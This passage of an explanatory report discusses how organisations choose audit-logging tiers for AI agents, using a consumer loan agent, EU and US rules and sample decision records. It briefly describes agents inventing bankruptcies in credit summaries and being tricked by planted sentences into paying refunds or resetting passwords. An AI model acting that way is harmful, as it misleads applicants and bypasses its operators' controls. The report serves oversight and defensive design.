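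Hong Kong's approach is closer to a logging rule. In its 2019 principles on AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority said it expects banks to build auditability into their systems and to keep audit logs and documentation long enough to support an investigation when something goes wrong. In 2024 it extended its consumer protection principles to generative AI and asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of use. These supervisory principles don't specify a log format or a retention period. A good Tier 1 log would largely meet the auditability principle.

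### Data that the lender must delete

In the EU, the GDPR limits how long all these records can be kept. Under the AI Act's express terms, data protection law overrides the Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict. The 2026 amendment adds a narrower rule that affects the live monitoring in Tier 3.

The lender may need data on ethnicity to find out whether its agent refuses some ethnic groups more often than others, but the GDPR normally restricts such data. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers and deployers to use them to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The lender must limit and document access to the data and must not pass them to anyone else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

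This data therefore should not go into the main audit trail, which the lender may need to keep for years. The lender could store ethnicity separately, run the comparison, and add only the result to the permanent record. An auditor could later see that the refusal rates differed by, say, two percentage points, but could not repeat the calculation.

### The declined loan in the EU and the US

The last column of the table gives the lowest FINOS tier that comes close to meeting each rule. In several rows, the lender also needs a test or safeguard that the tier does not include.

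| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires for the declined loan | How long | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | | | | |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19, from 2 December 2027 | The agent's provider, which may be the lender | Automatic log of the agent's steps, errors and versions | At least six months | Tier 1, if it includes content and versions |
| AI Act, Article 26(6), from the same date | The lender | The logs under its control | At least six months; banks keep them with their financial documentation | Tier 1 |
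| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The lender | How her data led to the refusal, in plain language | No fixed period | Tier 1 with counterfactual tests |
| Consumer credit directive | The lender | An explanation and, on request, a human review | Depends on national law | Tier 1 with counterfactual tests |
| AI Act, Article 86, start date disputed | The lender | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision | No fixed period | Tier 1 with counterfactual tests |
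| Digital Operational Resilience Act | The lender, if it is a bank | Logs protected against tampering and deletion | The bank sets the period | Tier 1 with protected storage |
| **US** | | | | |
| Regulation B | The lender | Accurate principal reasons, and the information used to reach them | 25 months | Tier 1 with counterfactual tests |
| Bank guidance on model risk | The lender, if it is a bank | Documentation and validation of the scoring tool | No fixed period | None |
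| **Other agents** | | | | |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Does not apply to the loan | Often three or six years | Part of Tier 3 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Does not apply to the loan | Six years for required documents | Tier 1 |

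## How should an organisation choose among the tiers?

For the declined loan, EU and US rules come close to requiring a good Tier 1 log and leave most of the rest to the lender. FINOS matches each tier to certain kinds of use, but the loan agent fits the descriptions of both Tier 2 and Tier 3 because it is customer-facing, regulated and fully autonomous.

### A procedure

A sensible first step is to list the agent's tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, links an agent's risk to the scope and reversibility of its actions and to its autonomy. It also separates tools that only read from tools that change something. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a guide for companies, adds three more risk factors, which are sensitive data, task complexity and the field's tolerance for error.

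Usually, only a few items on the list are dangerous. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The lender can then work through four steps:

1. Write down what the law requires it to record for each tool, and what it requires the lender to delete.
2. Ask the five questions in the table below about every tool that changes something or reveals personal data.
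3. Set the content, retention period, protection and access for the record, then name the nearest tier.
4. Write a plausible complaint and try to answer it from a sample record.

| Question | Answer for the loan agent | What a worrying answer calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the organisation undo the action? | Yes, but the applicant may lose a house purchase first | A record saved before the action |
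| Who is harmed by an error? | The applicant | Enough content to find the error |
| How much does the agent do before a person looks? | Everything | The full context and live monitoring |
| How sensitive are the data? | Very | Fewer readers, fewer copies and earlier deletion |
| Who may dispute the record? | The applicant, a regulator or a court | Fingerprints held by an outsider |

An organisation should not score the answers and add them up, because harmless data would then offset an irreversible action. Sensitive data also favour keeping less, even when the other four answers favour keeping more. The lender should usually limit who can read the records and delete them sooner, and leave out content only if no likely complaint depends on it.

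The table leaves out how likely the agent is to make a mistake. *CASEL* (2026) tested ways of ranking agent actions to decide which to verify before they run. Ranking by consequence left 44% less risk than ranking by the estimated chance of error, and combining the two reduced the remaining risk by only another 10%. The test concerned verification, not logging, but it suggests that consequence is a good first guide. Consequence is also easier to judge in advance than the chance of error.

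The sample complaint in step 4 reveals missing fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field the record omits, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied with it, however many events the record contains. If the applicant asks who authorised the refusal and the sample has no authority field, the lender can add one before the agent goes live.

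### Who decides, and when to review the choice

FINOS does not say who should sign the ADR for a use case. In its July 2026 reply to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, JPMorganChase calls for an identifiable person to be accountable for an agent's approved use and controls. For the loan agent, that is the head of consumer lending, who gave it authority to refuse applications. Engineers should draft the ADR because they know what the harness can capture, and the privacy officer should check it.

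The head of lending may prefer a thin record, since a full one could expose the department's mistakes, so internal audit should be able to veto a choice below what FINOS recommends. The ADR should also say who reads the records and how often. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026), a commentary on US government logging rules, warns that logging creates knowledge, which in turn creates duties. A lender would struggle to explain why nobody had read files that showed hundreds of invented bankruptcies.

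A signed ADR does not guarantee that the running system follows it. The governance pipeline that FINOS demonstrates with a loan agent checks controls automatically each time engineers build a new version. The lender could add a check that content capture is on, since OpenTelemetry leaves it off by default.

The lender should review the choice every year, and whenever it changes the model, adds a tool, raises the agent's limit or has an incident. An agent's autonomy can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. But an ADR that relied on a person approving every action would no longer describe what they did.

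Old logs can help the lender decide whether to approve a change, but they are rarely enough on their own. In sandbox tests for *agent-risk* (2026), the log alone was not enough to settle either of two decisions about letting an agent retry. Re-running only the cases that the log left unresolved led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many agent calls. That is a reason to keep enough context to re-run cases.

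### Four choices in one ladder

An organisation has to decide what to record, how long to keep it, how to protect it and who can check it. Each FINOS tier combines these choices, but they don't all change from one tier to the next. Each tier records more than the one below it, while cryptographic protection and outside checking are added only at Tier 3. Tier 0 retains almost nothing, and the other tiers don't set a retention period.

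A lender that wants a tamper-evident log would therefore choose the tier that also requires written reasons, decision trees and market conditions. This pairing isn't technically necessary, because a hash chain works equally well on short records. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as a separate scale, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones. They also describe Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call and stores a signed, hash-chained record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the one to 30 seconds a model call typically takes.

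Some useful designs don't fit any tier, such as a log with less content than Tier 1 but the protection of Tier 3. Suppose an agent resets employees' passwords. Its prompts contain security answers and temporary passwords, which the company should not store. The company can record only the time, the account, who asked, which identity check they passed and the result, then hash-chain these entries and anchor them every hour. If an intruder tricks the agent into resetting a director's password, investigators can list every reset up to the last anchor and show that nobody has removed one, but they can't read the message that tricked the agent.

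Another design keeps full content for seven days and salted fingerprints for years. A bank might use it for an agent that answers customers' questions, and send each customer a copy of the conversation with its salt. If a customer claims two years later that the agent promised to waive a fee, the bank can hash the customer's copy to check whether it is genuine. If nobody kept a copy, the fingerprint proves only that some conversation took place. This design would have served the loan applicant badly, because she complained a week after the refusal, when the lender would have been deleting the content.

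### The case for a simple ladder

The US government has tried both a tiered scheme and a more flexible one for its security logs. A 2021 memorandum set three levels above level 0. According to *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, each level was tied to the criticality of the events and to retention requirements. Agencies had until August 2023 to reach the top level. The congressional watchdog GAO's report *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that three of 23 agencies had done so, three were at level 1 and 17 were still at level 0.

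*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) withdrew that memorandum in May. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the replacement, each system gets separate ratings for its equipment inventory, log coverage, alerts, retention and log management. The lowest of the five becomes its overall level, so a system with encrypted logs from 95% of its equipment would still be at level 1 if it kept them for only six months.

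The agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and faced technical problems, which would have slowed them under any scheme, so their poor results don't prove that a tiered scheme is a bad choice. The tiers also made the failure easy to see, since one number per agency was enough to compare all 23.

Flexible schemes have their own problems. With four choices and four settings for each, an organisation could build 256 different records, so an auditor who visited ten lenders might find ten designs. A team under pressure can also justify almost any gap as a risk-based decision. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports a warning that a hasty move to the new matrix could leave agencies with blind spots. The matrix is also harder to keep consistent. In one appendix, Vought requires logs to be searchable for six months, but another appendix requires only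 three months at the level agencies must reach.

An organisation can keep most of the benefits of both. It can use the FINOS tier as the default and require anyone who departs from it to explain why in the ADR. It can then set the four choices separately and, as in the federal scheme, report the highest tier whose requirements it meets in full. The password log would count as Tier 0 with stronger protection, so an outsider would know not to expect any prompts.

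### Choosing by action

One agent may need different records for different actions. At a lender, looking up the lending policy hardly needs a record, but refusing an application does. Some products already distinguish between actions when they ask for human approval. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that four of the 30 agents they examined were browser agents that ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. A lender could use the same distinction to decide which actions get a full record.

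But a simple rule of this kind would have failed the applicant. The lender would have kept the refusal in full because it was the action with consequences, but the evidence of the mistake was in the credit file, which the agent only read, and in the summary that followed.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in a marketing agent that synchronised a promotional e-mail with an outside platform. The step looked routine and was risky only because the draft contained internal prices. A reviewer could learn this only by reconstructing the earlier steps.

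The harness should save every run in full to disk and decide what to keep when the run ends. It can reduce the record to a few lines if the agent only looked up a policy, but it should keep everything that led to a refusal or a payment.

Automatic checks can follow the same division. *LatentRiskBench* suggests checking actions with outside effects before they happen, and checking other actions later or by sampling. Its checks took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost $0.0028 per action. For a million loan applications a year with 20 tool calls each, checking every call would cost $56,000, compared with $2,800 for checking only the final decisions. The study checked finished runs and blocked nothing, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work in a live system.

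An alert can also trigger a higher level of record-keeping. If refusals suddenly double, the lender can stop all deletion, keep the full content of every run and anchor the log every few minutes. This works much better if the lender still has full records for the past week or month, because it can't recover what it has already deleted. The alert also has to go off in time. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide when to return to the normal level.

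### A coding assistant with review

Suppose the lender's programmers use an assistant under the conditions that best suit Tier 0. The assistant works on an isolated copy of the code with no customer data or live passwords, and a colleague reviews each change. Outsiders are also unlikely to dispute the record.

The reviewer is the weak point. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners said they check the result after the agent finishes, 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step (the answers overlap). A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors.

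The lender should choose Tier 0 with one addition, a log of the commands the assistant runs and the network connections it opens, kept for a year. Vought requires federal agencies to be able to retrieve their security logs for the same period. The assistant's log would show whether it had sent anything to an outside server, which the reviewed code would not. If someone later gives the assistant a live password, the lender should move it to Tier 1.

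### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

An online shop's agent can refund up to €200 without approval. The shop can correct a wrongly refused refund by paying later, and though it may not recover a refund paid by mistake, the loss is small and falls on the shop. The greater danger is repeated wrong payments, for example if customers discover a sentence that makes the agent pay every time. Investigators would need the full text of the chats to find that sentence.

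Tier 1 fits this agent, and the shop should record the full content of every run that ends in a refund or a refusal. It should save the record before the payment goes out and check each payment against its bank's list. The shop can keep this content for as long as customers can dispute a purchase, and it can delete chats about opening hours after a week. Written reasons add little for a €30 refund. An employee decides on refunds above €200, and the record should include what that employee saw.

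Outside anchoring is probably unnecessary. If the shop e-mails each customer a copy of the chat, the person most likely to dispute the record already has one.

### A hospital agent that reads patient files

An agent that finds test results and shows them to doctors needs more than the lightest record, because nobody can undo a disclosure to the wrong person. A rule based on reading and writing would give it the lightest record, since it cannot change a file. In Anthropic's sample, retrieving patient records for users was among the groups of actions with the highest average risk, at 4.4 on a scale of ten.

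The log therefore has to show who looked at whose file. For every request, the hospital should record the patient, the doctor, the agent, the time, the stated purpose, which parts of the file the agent opened and whether the system allowed the request. The hospital should not copy the file into the log, because that would create a second store of medical data. A reference to the version the agent read is enough, provided the records system keeps old versions.

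If the agent writes a summary that a doctor relies on, the summary belongs in the patient's file, where the next doctor can see it and the hospital's usual retention rules apply.

Patients may suspect the hospital's own staff of snooping, so the log needs strong protection. A US hospital should hash-chain it, anchor it daily, keep it for six years and give the compliance office a copy that the IT department can't alter. This design has the protection of Tier 3 but records less content than Tier 1 and leaves out written reasons.

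### The loan agent and its ADR

The loan agent works without review and handles sensitive data. Its errors harm people outside the company, and its records may end up in court. Those records need to include the full context of each decision and have protection that an outsider can verify. A written reason before every tool call is less useful, because it may omit what mattered to the decision.

A short ADR for this agent might read as follows. The retention period and the staffing are assumptions that a real lender would replace.

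| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Audit record for the consumer loan agent, 1 December 2026 |
| Decision | Tier 1 for all steps, plus a written reason before each final decision, a hash chain and daily anchoring |
| Context | One million applications a year. The agent approves or refuses loans up to €15,000 without review. |
| Main risks | Invented facts, unequal treatment, applicants' data leaking from the log, later changes to the log |
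| What we record | Full context, tool calls, results, authority, and versions of the model, prompt and policy. Bank statements only as monthly totals. |
| How long | Three years, our lawyers' estimate of the period for claims. Longer while a complaint is open. |
| Who can read it | Complaints staff, one case at a time. Searches across cases need two people. |
| Who can check it | Anyone with a record and its proof, against fingerprints held by a timestamping authority |
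| If recording fails | The agent may read but may not approve or refuse |
| Alternatives | Tier 0: we could not investigate complaints. Tier 2: reasons before every call add cost and little evidence. Tier 3: collects more personal data than we need. |
| Cost | About $285,000 a year with one full-time engineer, against $523,000 for Tier 3 |
| Known gaps | The provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. FINOS considers Tier 1 too low for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act; our lawyers disagree. |
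| Checks | A program compares every summary with the credit file. Staff review 1% of cases and monthly refusal rates by group. |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending. Internal audit and the privacy officer agreed. |
| Next review | 1 September 2027, before the Act's logging duties begin, or at any change of model, tools or limit |

The entry on known gaps is the most useful one to an auditor, though it is also the one a lender will be most tempted to leave out. Without it, the auditor would have to discover the disagreement with FINOS independently and could not tell whether the lender had considered it.

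### Dividing the work

A lender that buys its agent can't carry out this ADR alone. The agent's developer has to build a harness that can save inputs, arguments, results and, where possible, the plans the agent rejected. It should also let users look up what the agent did for them. The deployer then switches on the parts it needs, protects the log and makes sure alerts reach someone who can act on them.

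In practice the line is often unclear. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that companies build on another firm's platform as joint products, in which neither side fully controls or can see the other's contribution. JPMorganChase told the Financial Stability Board that banks sometimes depend on what their suppliers are able and willing to disclose, and asked for minimum standards.

When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that passes tasks between them should link their audit trails. If the loan agent asks another company's agent to verify an applicant's income, an investigator may be unable to match the two companies' records, even if each company logged its own part perfectly. The coordinating software should give the whole job one identifier, which every agent must record and pass on.

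A broken link is hard to repair afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. With all the agents' identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time.

### What organisations do now

There is little good evidence on which records organisations keep. The most systematic source is the index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Ten showed detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

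The index carefully documents 45 facts about each agent. A second person checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, though only four sent substantive comments. But the index describes what products offer, so a bank using one of the twelve may still keep excellent records in its own gateway, and one using any of the ten may delete every trace.

In Anthropic's data from actual use, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified each call in isolation, all the calls were to one provider's models, and nearly half came from software engineering. The data also don't show what the customers stored.

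Surveys of practitioners are still small. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which describes itself as the first large-scale study of agents in real use, surveyed 306 people, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI systems at work. JPMorganChase calls many practices for governing agents "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry. None of these sources counts how many organisations work at each FINOS tier, so a lender can't yet compare its choice with other lenders' choices.
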